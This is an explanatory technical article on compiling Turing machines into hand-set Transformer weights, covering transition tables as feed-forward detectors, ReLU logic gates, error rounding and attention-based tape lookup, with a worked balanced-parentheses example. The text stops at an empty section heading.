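# Compiling Turing machines into Transformer weights

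## Turing machines, Transformers and what must be matched between them

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of computation that Alan Turing published in 1936. It has a finite table of rules and a tape, which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. A Transformer is the kind of neural network that large language models use. Compiling a Turing machine into a Transformer means setting the network's weights directly from the machine's rule table, without training on data, so that running the network reproduces the machine's run exactly.

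Work on this began with the question of what neural networks can compute. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the early 1990s that a recurrent network, one that feeds its own output back in as input, can simulate any Turing machine. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved the same for a Transformer in 2019. These results were proofs on paper, but Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, has since turned two such constructions into software that takes a rule table and returns a working network. Every weight in that network has a known function, unlike the weights in a trained network. Compiled networks are therefore well suited to studying how large a network must be to run a program of a given size and what accounts for that size, which is hard to study in a trained network.

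### The machine

The tape is a row of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite tape alphabet Γ. A tape head, the machine's read-write position, stands on one cell. At every moment the machine is in one of a finite set of states Q. Its whole behaviour follows from the transition table δ, which pairs a state and a symbol with an action:

δ(q, a) = (q′, b, m), where m is −1 (left) or +1 (right).

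In one step, the machine reads the symbol a under the tape head, looks up the entry for (q, a), writes b over a, moves the tape head one cell in direction m and enters state q′. The machine stops when it enters a halting state. The machine size is the number of table entries, |Q| times |Γ|.

Turing called a full snapshot of the machine a "complete configuration". It consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the current state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains. A step changes the symbol in at most one cell and moves the head by one cell, leaving the rest of the tape unchanged. The definition doesn't limit the tape's length or the running time, but a run that halts uses only a finite number of steps, T, and of cells, s.

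Turing also showed that a single fixed machine, called a universal Turing machine, can run any other machine from a description on its tape. In Turing's version the tape has two regions. One holds the simulated machine's rules, written in letters, with state i as a D followed by i copies of A and symbol j as a D followed by j copies of C. The other holds the simulated machine's successive configurations in the same notation. For each simulated step, the universal machine compares the latest configuration with the rules one by one until it finds the rule that applies, then writes out the next configuration with that rule's changes. Its own table stays the same however large the simulated program is. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which states that any problem an effective procedure can solve can also be solved by a Turing machine. If the thesis is true, a network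 that runs a universal machine can compute anything computable, given enough time and tape.

### A small machine to carry through

Bates's example machine decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has a closing partner in the right order. It has six states. The machine starts in I, scans right for a closing parenthesis in R, scans left for the matching opening one in M, and verifies that nothing is left over in V. True and False are the halting states. The alphabet has five symbols: the two parentheses, B and E to mark the beginning and end of the input, and an asterisk that replaces parentheses already matched. The machine needs eleven rules, and the table below gives the symbol to write, the direction of the move and the next state for each. The table omits the halting states because they have no rules.

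| State | Reading `B` | Reading `(` | Reading `)` | Reading `*` | Reading `E` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | `B`, right, R | – | – | – | – |
| R | – | `(`, right, R | `*`, left, M | `*`, right, R | `E`, left, V |
| M | `*`, left, False | `*`, right, R | – | `*`, left, M | – |
| V | `B`, right, True | `*`, left, False | – | `*`, left, V | – |

The machine has 6 states and 5 symbols, so its size is 6 × 5 = 30. Of the 30 entries in its transition table, 19 are empty. Ten of these belong to the states True and False, where the machine has already stopped, and the other nine never come up on a properly marked tape.

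On the input `B()E` the machine passes through ten configurations in nine steps. Cells count from 0.

| Configuration | State | Tape | Tape head on cell | Symbol read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I | `B()E` | 0 | `B` |
| 1 | R | `B()E` | 1 | `(` |
| 2 | R | `B()E` | 2 | `)` |
| 3 | M | `B(*E` | 1 | `(` |
| 4 | R | `B**E` | 2 | `*` |
| 5 | R | `B**E` | 3 | `E` |
| 6 | V | `B**E` | 2 | `*` |
| 7 | V | `B**E` | 1 | `*` |
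| 8 | V | `B**E` | 0 | `B` |
| 9 | True | `B**E` | 1 | halted |

Unbalanced inputs end in False in one of two ways. On `B)E`, the machine searches left for a matching `(`, reaches B instead and halts after three steps. On `B(E`, it reaches the end, moves back left to check for unmatched parentheses, finds the `(` and halts after four steps.

### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer processes a sequence of tokens, and for each position in the sequence it keeps one vector of d numbers. The number d is the width. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the standard definition, which starts by turning the token wᵢ at position i into a vector:

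xᵢ = WE(wᵢ) + PE(i).

WE is the embedding, a fixed vector for each token, and PE is the position code, a vector that depends only on i. The designer of a compiled model chooses the individual coordinates, which rarely mean anything obvious in a trained model. States and symbols usually get a one-hot code, a vector with a single 1 whose place identifies the item. With the six states above in the order of the text, R is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Bates uses binary digits for the position code.

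Positions exchange information only through attention. An attention head is one lookup, and three matrices define it. Position i forms a query W_Q xᵢ, and every position j offers a key W_K xⱼ and a value W_V xⱼ. The score of j for i measures how well key and query agree:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d_k,

where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. A weighting function turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and the attention head returns the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ. In models that generate text, a mask restricts j to positions up to and including i.

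The weighting function in practical models is softmax, αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k)). Softmax gives every visible position some weight, so it mixes the symbol under the tape head with its neighbours, but simulating a machine requires that symbol alone. Most constructions therefore assume hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position and averages over ties. If J is the set of positions with the top score, then αᵢⱼ = 1/|J| for j in J and 0 elsewhere. For scores 0, 1 and 1, softmax yields weights of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, while hard attention yields 0, 0.5 and 0.5 (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024, *Transformers and Turing Machines*). Some authors break ties towards the leftmost or rightmost position instead, and *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines all these variants side by side. Averaging over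 t tied positions produces fractions such as 1/t, which take more bits to store exactly as t grows.

A lookup by address shows how a designer uses this. Suppose position i has somehow computed a number p and needs the value stored at position p. Chiang and colleagues include i and i² in the position code, so the query can be (p, 1) and the key of position j can be (2j, −j²). Leaving out the constant √d_k, the score is

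2pj − j² = p² − (j − p)².

The attention score peaks at j = p, and every other position scores at least 1 less. Hard attention then returns exactly the value at p. Softmax can come close if the designer magnifies the gap. Bates multiplies all scores by 9999, so a position that originally scored 1 below the peak gets a weight of about e^(−9999), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

The network adds the output of its attention heads to the vector that was already there, after an output matrix W_O has placed each result in the right coordinates:

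yᵢ = xᵢ + (sum over attention heads of W_O times the head's output).

Because of this residual addition, a coordinate that no component writes to keeps its value from layer to layer, so the vector in a compiled network works like a small set of registers. Yang and colleagues use the residual addition to keep early results available to later layers.

A feed-forward layer follows. It acts on each position separately and adds its result in the same way:

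zᵢ = yᵢ + W₂ ReLU(W₁ yᵢ + b₁) + b₂, with ReLU(u) = max(0, u) in each coordinate.

Each row of W₁ and its corresponding entry in b₁ define one hidden unit, which outputs a positive number when a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Attention and feed-forward together form one Transformer layer, and a forward pass sends the sequence through L such layers. In a text-generating model, the last position's final vector determines the next token. Practical networks also rescale their vectors between layers, which is called layer normalization. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave it out of their definition but warn that layer normalization can drastically change what the architecture can express.

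### Why one pass is not enough

A Turing machine can run for any number of steps, but a Transformer's forward pass always has L layers. Longer inputs make the computation wider but not deeper. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain that within one pass a vector can draw only on vectors in the layer below, so a chain of dependent results has at most L links.

If a Transformer has a fixed number of layers and uses numbers of O(log n) bits for an input of length n, its whole forward pass can be reproduced by a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The class of problems such circuits solve is TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that this bound holds even when the width grows polynomially with the input, since the network still performs only a constant number of attention operations. Whether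 TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems is an open question. Either way, a compiler for arbitrary Turing machines cannot rely on a single pass, because a pass takes polynomial time and some machines solve problems that no polynomial-time procedure can.

The balanced-parentheses machine is not one of these. As Yang and colleagues note, earlier researchers have built hard-attention Transformers that match parentheses directly, without a Turing machine. A clever designer can often find a parallel shortcut for a particular problem, but a compiler works only from the table and must be correct for every table, including those with no shortcut.

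Trained networks show the same limit on a task that has a table but no tape. He and colleagues asked small Transformers for the product of a sequence of elements from a finite group, such as the 60-element group A₅. This can be computed from left to right by keeping one running product and updating it from a multiplication table. Models that wrote out the running product after every element solved every length tested, from 8 to 128. Models that had to answer at once did well only on short sequences, and the length at which their accuracy collapsed increased with the number of layers.

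So the network must run repeatedly, and there are two ways to arrange that. In the first, each forward pass appends one token or vector to the context, and the next pass reads the longer context. This is called a generation step, and language models use it to write out a chain of thought. If F is the map from a context to the next token, each step turns a context w into w followed by F(w). What a Transformer can compute depends on the number of steps. According to the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, a Transformer with O(log n)-bit numbers stays inside TC⁰ if the number of tokens it generates grows only as log n. A Transformer with hard attention that generates polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the polynomial-time problems, and with no bound on the number of tokens, a Transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

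The alternative is a looped Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly to the same positions, overwriting their vectors each time, so depth grows without new weights. Looping alone adds computation time but no memory, because a fixed number of positions with a fixed number of bits each can take only finitely many values. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, adds memory by appending one blank position to the context after every pass. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, combine looping with token generation by running a looped block several times for each generated token, so most machine steps produce no token.

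### What has to go where

A compiler has to store each part of the machine somewhere in the network. The transition table is finite and never changes during a run, so the weights are the natural place for it. The state changes at every step but takes only |Q| values, so a few coordinates of one vector can hold it. The tape has no fixed size, so neither the weights nor a vector of fixed width and precision can hold it. The compiler therefore has to store the tape in the context, the sequence of positions that attention can read.

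In configuration 8 of the trace on `B()E`, the machine is in state V and needs the symbol in cell 0, which is B. It last visited that cell eight steps earlier, and state V does not record what was there. In configuration 4, the symbol it needs dates from only two steps earlier. The network has to recover the right symbol at every step, over distances that depend on the tape head's path and can grow as long as the run itself.

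As distances grow, the addresses must also get longer. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that in their model, where every number has a fixed number of digits, no single Transformer can reproduce certain machines, including one for arithmetic, on inputs of every length. This is partly because the position code eventually repeats at fixed precision. Many constructions avoid the problem by setting limits in advance. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) restates earlier proofs as showing that, given bounds on running time and tape, there is a Transformer that is correct on every input within both. Bates's software likewise takes a maximum T, and for T = 100 it uses seven binary digits to number steps and cells.

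Researchers have found three ways to store the tape in the context. The network can keep a log, adding an entry for each write and finding a cell's contents by searching for the latest write to that cell. It can give every tape cell its own context position and rewrite the vectors at those positions on each pass. Or it can store the tape as a queue, reading symbols from a fixed distance back and appending new ones at the end.

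## The transition table as a feed-forward layer

A compiler usually writes the transition table δ into the weights of a feed-forward layer. Suppose one vector already holds the current state and the symbol under the tape head, both in one-hot code. Let s_q be the coordinate that equals 1 when the machine is in state q, and v_a the coordinate that equals 1 when it reads symbol a. The compiler creates one hidden unit for each table entry (q, a):

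h(q, a) = ReLU(s_q + v_a − 1).

Each hidden unit detects one state–symbol pair (q, a). The sum s_q + v_a is 2 for the pair that applies at the current step and at most 1 for every other pair. Subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU therefore leaves one unit with output 1 and the rest with output 0. The output weights of the active unit then write the next state, the new symbol and the move.

Wei, Chen and Ma (2023) took this circuit from the 2019 proof by Pérez, Marinković and Barceló and used it to simulate Turing machines in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*. Bates follows them. Others arrived at the same design for different purposes. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, uses it for finite automata, which have states but no tape. *ALTA* (2024) describes a compiler for general symbolic programs in which each hidden unit records whether one rule of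 the program applies.

### One rule in numbers

In configuration 2 of the trace on `B()E`, the machine is in state R and reads `)`. The rule for this pair is to write `*`, move left and enter state M. With the states in the order I, R, M, V, True, False and the symbols in the order `B`, `(`, `)`, `*`, `E`, the state code is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the symbol code is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Here are the rows of W₁ for three of the thirty detectors, with what each computes on this input.

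| Detector | Weights on states | Weights on symbols | Bias | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R, `)`) | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (R, `(`) | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (M, `(`) | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Of the 29 detectors that stay at zero, nine match either the state or the symbol and have a sum of 0. The other twenty match neither and have a sum of −1.

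W₂ has one column for each detector and one row for each output coordinate. These are six of its rows, restricted to the same three detectors:

| Output coordinate | (R, `)`) | (R, `(`) | (M, `(`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| next state R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| next state M | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| write `(` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| write `*` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| move left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| move right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first detector is on, so the layer outputs the first column, which encodes state M, symbol `*` and a left move. Across all thirty detectors, the row for "next state M" contains two 1s because two rules lead to M. The row's output is the sum of those two detectors, which are never on together, so it is always 0 or 1.

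### Clearing the old values

The residual connection causes a problem here because it adds the new values to the old ones. The state coordinates in the example would become (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which encodes both R and M. In the next step the machine reads `(`, so the detectors for (R, `(`) and (M, `(`) would both fire, and the network would write both `(` and `*` into the same cell.

Musat solves this with a second kind of hidden unit. To clear a coordinate c, the compiler adds the unit ReLU(c) with an output weight of −1 into c. The result is c − ReLU(c), which is 0 as long as c is not negative. All hidden units read the vector as it was before the layer, so the layer clears and writes in the same pass. In the example, the coordinate for R becomes 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and the one for M becomes 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. When a rule keeps the machine in R, the coordinate for R becomes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

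The same feed-forward weights act on every position in the context, so a clearing unit clears its coordinate everywhere. This works for the state, which Musat stores only at the position under the tape head. But Musat's context also holds the tape, one cell per position, and clearing the symbol coordinates would erase all of it. So Musat uses the detector to change the symbol, with an output weight of −1 on the old symbol and +1 on the new one. If the rule writes back the symbol it read, the two weights cancel.

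Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by using feed-forward layers without a residual addition. Their layer has to copy every coordinate that should survive, which takes one extra hidden unit per coordinate, and W₂ doesn't copy the old state. In Bates's version of the example, the hidden layer has 59 copying units and 30 detectors. *ALTA* keeps the residual addition and includes rules that reset one attention layer's results to a null value before the next attention layer writes there.

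Residual addition is useful for counters. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which modifies the ALTA compiler, updates a running sum with only two rules, one to add 1 and one to subtract 1. The rules work for any current value because the residual connection adds their output to that value.

### The logic gates behind the detectors

A detector is an AND gate, and ReLU units can compute the other logic gates too. For inputs x and y that are exactly 0 or 1:

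| Gate | ReLU form |
|---|---|
| NOT x | ReLU(1 − x) |
| x AND y | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
| x NOR y (neither) | ReLU(1 − x − y) |
| x OR y | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) |
| x XOR y (exactly one) | ReLU(OR + NAND − 1), where NAND = 1 − AND |

An AND of k binary inputs is ReLU(x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1)). OR is the negation of NOR, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), because the simpler ReLU(x + y) would give 2 when both inputs are 1.

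XOR needs more than one layer because no single unit can compute it. Suppose ReLU(w₁x + w₂y + b) did. It must output 0 on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. It must also output a positive number on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which contradicts the first sum. Two hidden units followed by a sum are enough, for example ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

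The parentheses machine's transition table needs a hidden layer because it contains an XOR. In state M the machine moves right on `(` and left on `B`, while in state V it moves left on `(` and right on `B`. Suppose a network without hidden units gave each state and each symbol a weight and moved right whenever the total passed a threshold. The two entries that move right would have the same combined weight as the two that move left, because each pair uses M, V, `(` and `B` once. The first pair therefore couldn't both be above the threshold while the second pair were both below it. Dhayalkar calls the transitions of an automaton "linearly separable", which is true of each individual detector but not of outputs such as this move.

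Compilers also need XOR for arithmetic. If the tape head's address is a binary number, moving one cell means adding or subtracting 1. When you add two binary digits, the sum digit is their XOR and the carry is their AND. Bates computes both in three ReLU layers. The first produces AND and NOR, the second negates them to get NAND and OR, and the third combines these into the sum digit and the carry.

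### Rounding away small errors

These gates are all designed for inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the state coordinate and the symbol coordinate are both 1 − e, for some small error e. The matching detector outputs (1 − e) + (1 − e) − 1 = 1 − 2e, and this value goes into the new state and the new symbol. If every symbol the machine reads is as inaccurate as its state, the error doubles at each step. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.64 after six steps, and no detector fires at the seventh.

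Wei and colleagues prevent this with a rounding function built from two ReLU units:

round(z) = 3 ReLU(z − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(z − 2/3).

The rounding function outputs 0 for any z up to 1/3 and 1 for any z from 2/3 upwards, and rises linearly in between. Applied to each coordinate after a step, it turns 0.98 back into exactly 1 and 0.02 into exactly 0. The next step then starts without any error, so errors don't accumulate over a long run, provided that no single step introduces an error of more than 1/3.

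They illustrate the effect with a chain of d layers that each multiply by a weight of 1, where the final answer depends on whether the product exceeds 0.5. If every weight is too small by 3/d, the product falls to about e⁻³, or 0.05, and the answer flips. For 300 layers, that means weights of 0.99 instead of 1, and in longer chains even smaller errors flip the answer. With rounding after every layer, each weight can be off by as much as a third without changing the answer, however long the chain is.

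In the full simulator, Wei and colleagues insert two ReLU layers for rounding after every group of layers. They treat a run of T steps as one network with depth on the order of T log T, and prove a lower bound on how far the weights can shift before the answer changes. The bound does not depend on the depth and shrinks only polynomially as |Q|, |Γ| and log T grow. Bates omits the rounding layers because 32-bit arithmetic represents 0 and 1 exactly, and lists the network's tolerance to changes in its weights as an open question.

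Rounding works because 0 and 1 are the only valid values. Bates also compiles a recurrent network that stores a whole stack of symbols in the digits of one number. A small deviation in that number could be real data, so the network can't round it away. In one version, the error grows by a factor of 40 each time the network removes a symbol.

### Networks that rescale their vectors

The detector also relies on a fixed threshold, the −1 in its formula. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) compiles arithmetic circuits into pretrained language models, whose feed-forward layers have no bias terms. Musat's layers have none either, and use a coordinate that always holds 1 instead. This is not enough in Sah's models because they apply RMSNorm, a form of layer normalization that divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The division multiplies the whole vector, including the constant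 coordinate, by a factor λ that varies more than 250-fold between tokens, so a ReLU detector would output λ instead of 1.

These models also use gated units, which pass one weighted sum through a smooth function and multiply the result by another weighted sum. Sah proves that the output of one such layer shrinks at least as fast as λ² when the scale λ approaches zero, so no single layer can produce a clean 0 or 1 at every scale. The solution takes two layers. The first computes a number p that is close to zero unless the input passes the threshold. The second sums gated units with exponentially spaced weights to approximate p/p, which is 1 at any scale. This sum stays near zero when p is close enough to zero.

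A network built from scratch doesn't need this. If every vector contains the same number of 1s and otherwise only 0s, λ is constant and the designer can correct for it in the weights.

### Shorter codes for the state

A binary code for the state takes only ⌈log₂ |Q|⌉ coordinates, so three binary digits can replace the six state coordinates of the example. If R has the code 001, with digits b₁, b₂ and b₃, the detector for R reading `)` becomes

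ReLU(b₃ − b₁ − b₂ + v − 1),

where v is the coordinate for `)`. Digits that must be 0 get a weight of −1. State V, with the code 011, gives 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the detector stays off.

The vector gets shorter, but each detector reads four coordinates instead of two. For a machine with 1,000 states, the state code shrinks from 1,000 coordinates to 10, while each detector reads 11. The number of detectors is still |Q| times |Γ|, because the code affects only how a unit recognises its entry. Dhayalkar proves that binary codes work with threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. ReLU units work equally well here because, on exact inputs, the sum inside a detector is a whole number no greater than 1. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* uses the same idea to reduce the number of weights, storing each two-valued variable in one coordinate instead of two.

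One detector per entry is enough for any table, but some tables need fewer. In state M the example machine writes `*` whatever it reads, so a single unit ReLU(s_M) could write the symbol for all of M's rules. Other designs don't use separate detectors. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) presents a ReLU network, adapted from work by Bournez and colleagues, that carries out one machine step with a width of only 3, too narrow for thirty detectors side by side. The network stores the tape as digits of base-4 numbers, so it needs more precision as the tape grows.

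### Why attention is a poor place for the table

An attention head looks things up by choosing between positions in the context. When the transition table is in the weights, no position holds its entries, so the head cannot look them up this way.

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) shows that attention heads can compute the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. The construction adds a bias token to the context and a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and to that token. Let x be the weighted sum of a hidden unit's inputs. The head gives the position itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −x, so softmax assigns the position a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The value is x at the position and 0 at the bias token, so the head returns x/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the SiLU function, which smoothly approximates ReLU and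 gets closer to it as the designer scales up the weights.

One attention head therefore replaces one hidden unit, so the example would need thirty heads, plus the bias token and the unusual mask. Huben and Morris also point to an existing architecture that gives attention a fixed set of extra vectors to attend to. If each table entry had its own key and value, a single head could hold the whole table, using s_q + v_a as the score. But the thirty keys would contain the same numbers as the detectors' rows in W₁, and the thirty values the same numbers as their columns in W₂, so the table would take up as much space as it does in the feed-forward layer.

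## The tape as a log of past writes, read back by attention

The log is the oldest of the three ways to keep the tape in the context, though it never stores the tape itself. Each generation step simulates one machine step and appends a record of the symbol written, the direction of the move and the new state. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) introduced this layout, and *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gave the longer version of the proof.

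A log is enough because a cell can only change while the tape head is on it. The machine also writes a symbol at every step, even if it is the one it has just read, so a cell always contains what the most recent visit left there. Let step t lead from configuration t − 1 to configuration t, and let c_t be the cell under the tape head during that step. To find the symbol in cell c, the network applies three rules in order:

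- If an earlier step wrote to c, take the symbol from the latest such step.
- Otherwise, if the input covers c, take the input symbol.
- Otherwise the cell is blank.

For the parentheses machine on `B()E`, the log looks like this. The fourth column shows where each symbol comes from.

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Source | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | `B` | input | `B` | +1 | R |
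| 2 | 1 | `(` | input | `(` | +1 | R |
| 3 | 2 | `)` | input | `*` | −1 | M |
| 4 | 1 | `(` | step 2 | `*` | +1 | R |
| 5 | 2 | `*` | step 3 | `*` | +1 | R |
| 6 | 3 | `E` | input | `E` | −1 | V |
| 7 | 2 | `*` | step 5 | `*` | −1 | V |
| 8 | 1 | `*` | step 4 | `*` | −1 | V |
| 9 | 0 | `B` | step 1 | `B` | +1 | True |

At step 5 the tape head returns to cell 2. The input has `)` there, but step 3 replaced it with `*`. If the lookup returned `)`, the machine would search for a matching `(` again, move left past the `*` in cell 1, reach `B` and reject a balanced string. At step 8 the log contains two writes to cell 1, `(` from step 2 and `*` from step 4. State V treats `(` as an unmatched parenthesis, so if the lookup returned the older write, the machine would also end in False.

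The network therefore has to find the tape head's address and then the latest write to that address. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so a token can record a move but not an address, because addresses grow without limit. Attention also has no built-in preference for later entries. The constructions below solve both problems and differ mainly in how they represent numbers.

### Addresses as averages

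The tape head starts on cell 0, so its address is the sum of all moves so far. Attention can compute the average move, which is this sum divided by the number of moves. Pérez and colleagues set all queries and keys to zero, so every entry gets the same score and hard attention weights them equally. With the moves as values, the attention head returns c_{t+1}/t after step t, where c_{t+1} is the tape head's new address. After four steps of the example, this is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 2/4.

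The network works with the fraction directly, without multiplying by 4 to recover the address 2. It takes 1/t from the position code, which consists of 1, i, 1/i and 1/i². A second average, over each entry's previous move, gives c_t/t, where c_t is the address that step t writes to.

For the lookup after step t, the query is (c_{t+1}/t, 1/t, 1/(3t²)), and the entry for step u offers the key (1/u, −c_u/u, 1/u²). Their dot product is

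(c_{t+1} − c_u)/(tu) + 1/(3t²u²).

The score is minus the absolute value of this number, so attention picks the entry whose dot product is closest to zero. If step u wrote to the right cell, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1/(3t²). If it wrote to another cell, the first term is at least 1/(tu) in size. The second term can cancel at most a third of that, which leaves at least 2/(3t²), so entries for the right cell always score higher. Their dot product is 1/(3t²u²), which shrinks as u grows, so attention picks the latest one.

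Before step 5 the network has t = 4 and looks for cell 2:

| Entry u | Cell | Symbol written | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | `B` | 0.521 |
| 2 | 1 | `(` | 0.130 |
| 3 | 2 | `*` | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1 | `*` | 0.064 |

Entry 3 is closest to zero, so the attention head returns `*`. Before step 8, the two writes to cell 1 have dot products of 0.0017 (step 2) and 0.0004 (step 4), so the head selects the later write.

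When the tape head enters a cell for the first time, no log entry matches that cell. On a tape that extends only to the right, the new cell is just to the right of the one the tape head left, and the attention head selects the most recent entry, u = t. That entry can never be a real match, because the tape head moves at every step. The attention head returns the entry's number along with its symbol, so the network can detect this case and substitute a blank.

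Pérez and colleagues first modify the machine so that it walks across the whole input and writes each symbol back. This puts the input into the log, so input symbols need no separate rule after the walk. During the walk, the network gets the symbols from an encoder, a separate part of the Transformer that reads the input. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough for any machine and any running time. The first decoder layer applies the transition table, the second computes the average, and the third does the lookup.

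This constant depth depends on two unusual features. One is the scoring function, which uses the absolute value of the dot product, while standard attention uses the dot product itself. The earlier lookup by address, with score 2pj − j², avoids absolute values but needs the square of every logged address. Averaging doesn't produce these squares, and a ReLU layer cannot compute them exactly for addresses of unlimited size.

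The construction also needs precision that grows with the length of the run, because the position code contains i, which grows without bound, and 1/i², which shrinks towards zero. Pérez and colleagues argue that their model cannot do without this growing precision. Without position codes, their network gives the same output for any two strings that contain the same symbols in the same proportions, such as `aabb` and `aaabbb`. At fixed precision there are only finitely many different position codes, so adding them amounts to using a larger alphabet, and the same limitation remains. For a run of T steps, about log T bits are enough.

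### Binary addresses and a search over step numbers

Wei and colleagues set out to bound the number of examples needed to train a network, so they wanted one that still works when its weights shift slightly. A construction that relies on differences as small as 1/T² fails this requirement. They therefore write step numbers and addresses in binary, with one coordinate for each of the w = ⌈log₂ T⌉ digits, so nine steps need four digits.

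Each generation step appends a vector that already contains the address, so the next step only has to add or subtract 1 rather than recompute the address from all past moves. Two coordinates record whether the move goes left or right. The network subtracts the "left" coordinate from the address and then adds the "right" one. One of them is 0, so only the other changes the address.

The addition starts at the lowest digit, with the "right" coordinate as the first carry. At each digit, the XOR gate described earlier computes the new digit and the AND gate computes the next carry. Subtraction works the same way, except that a digit passes on a borrow only if it is 0 and receives a borrow. In step 4 the tape head moves from cell 1 to cell 2, so the network adds 1 to 0001. The lowest digit becomes 1 XOR 1 = 0 with a carry of 1, the next becomes 0 XOR 1 = 1 with a carry of 0, and the result is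 0010.

This is a ripple-carry adder. Each digit depends on the carry from the digit below, so the number of feed-forward layers grows with w. The network can avoid this growth when it adds 1, because the carry into a digit is 1 exactly when all lower digits are 1, and a single hidden unit can compute that AND. The adder alone therefore doesn't require a deeper network as T grows.

To compare two binary numbers, the attention layers replace each 0 with −1. The dot product of two w-digit codes is then w if they are equal and at most w − 2 if they differ. The construction also adds a null key, which belongs to no entry and has a value of zero and a constant score, here w − 1. Attention therefore selects the null key unless some entry has a matching address, so one attention layer is enough to determine whether any earlier step wrote to the cell.

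If an earlier step wrote to the target address, the network finds the number of the latest such step one binary digit at a time, starting with the highest. When it has found the first j digits, the query contains the target address, these j digits and a 1. The key of each entry contains that entry's address and the first j + 1 digits of its step number. An entry scores w + j + 1 if it has the right address, the same first j digits and a 1 as its next digit. Every other entry scores at most w + j − 1, and the null key scores w + j. If an entry scores higher than the null key, the next digit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. This finds the latest step because, of two numbers that start with the same digits, the one with a 1 in the next place is larger.

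Before step 5 the network looks for the latest write to cell 2, or 0010 in binary. After two rounds it has found the digits 00. These are the scores in the third round:

| Entry | Step number | Cell | Score for address | Score for known digits | Score for next digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0000 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0010 | 0001 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0011 | 0010 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
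| 4 | 0100 | 0001 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| null key | – | – | – | – | – | 6 |

Entry 3 scores higher than the null key, so the third digit is 1. The fourth round also yields 1, so the step number is 0011, or 3. A final attention layer attends to the entry with this address and step number and copies its symbol, `*`. Before step 8, cell 1 is written twice, at steps 2 (0010) and 4 (0100). The second round yields 1, which rules out step 2, and the search ends at step 4.

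Another attention layer looks up the same cell in the input. At step 5 it finds `)`, which gives the network two candidates for the symbol. Feed-forward layers then compute three flags. The first is 1 if the log contains a write to the cell, the second if it doesn't but the input covers the cell, and the third if neither does. Exactly one flag is 1, so when the network combines each flag with its candidate symbol through an AND gate, only one symbol gets through. That symbol is `*` at step 5, whereas it was `)` at step 3, when the log contained no write to cell 2.

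The log lookup takes w + 2 attention layers: one to check that a write exists, w to find its step number, and one to copy the symbol. For a million steps, that is 22 layers. Using this many layers keeps every attention score a whole number, so the highest score exceeds any lower score by at least 1. Several entries can tie for the highest score during the search, but they all carry the same value, so averaging over them gives that value.

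Wei and colleagues append whole vectors to the context, and these carry the address to the next step. A language model appends tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a single token can't hold an address. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* adapts the construction to tokens. If addresses have r digits, the network writes out the tape head's address after every r machine steps, one digit per token. Between these writes, it computes the current address by reading the last one it wrote and adding the moves made since then, one per layer. The r extra tokens come only once every r steps, so the total number of tokens stays proportional to T.

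### The layer-norm hash

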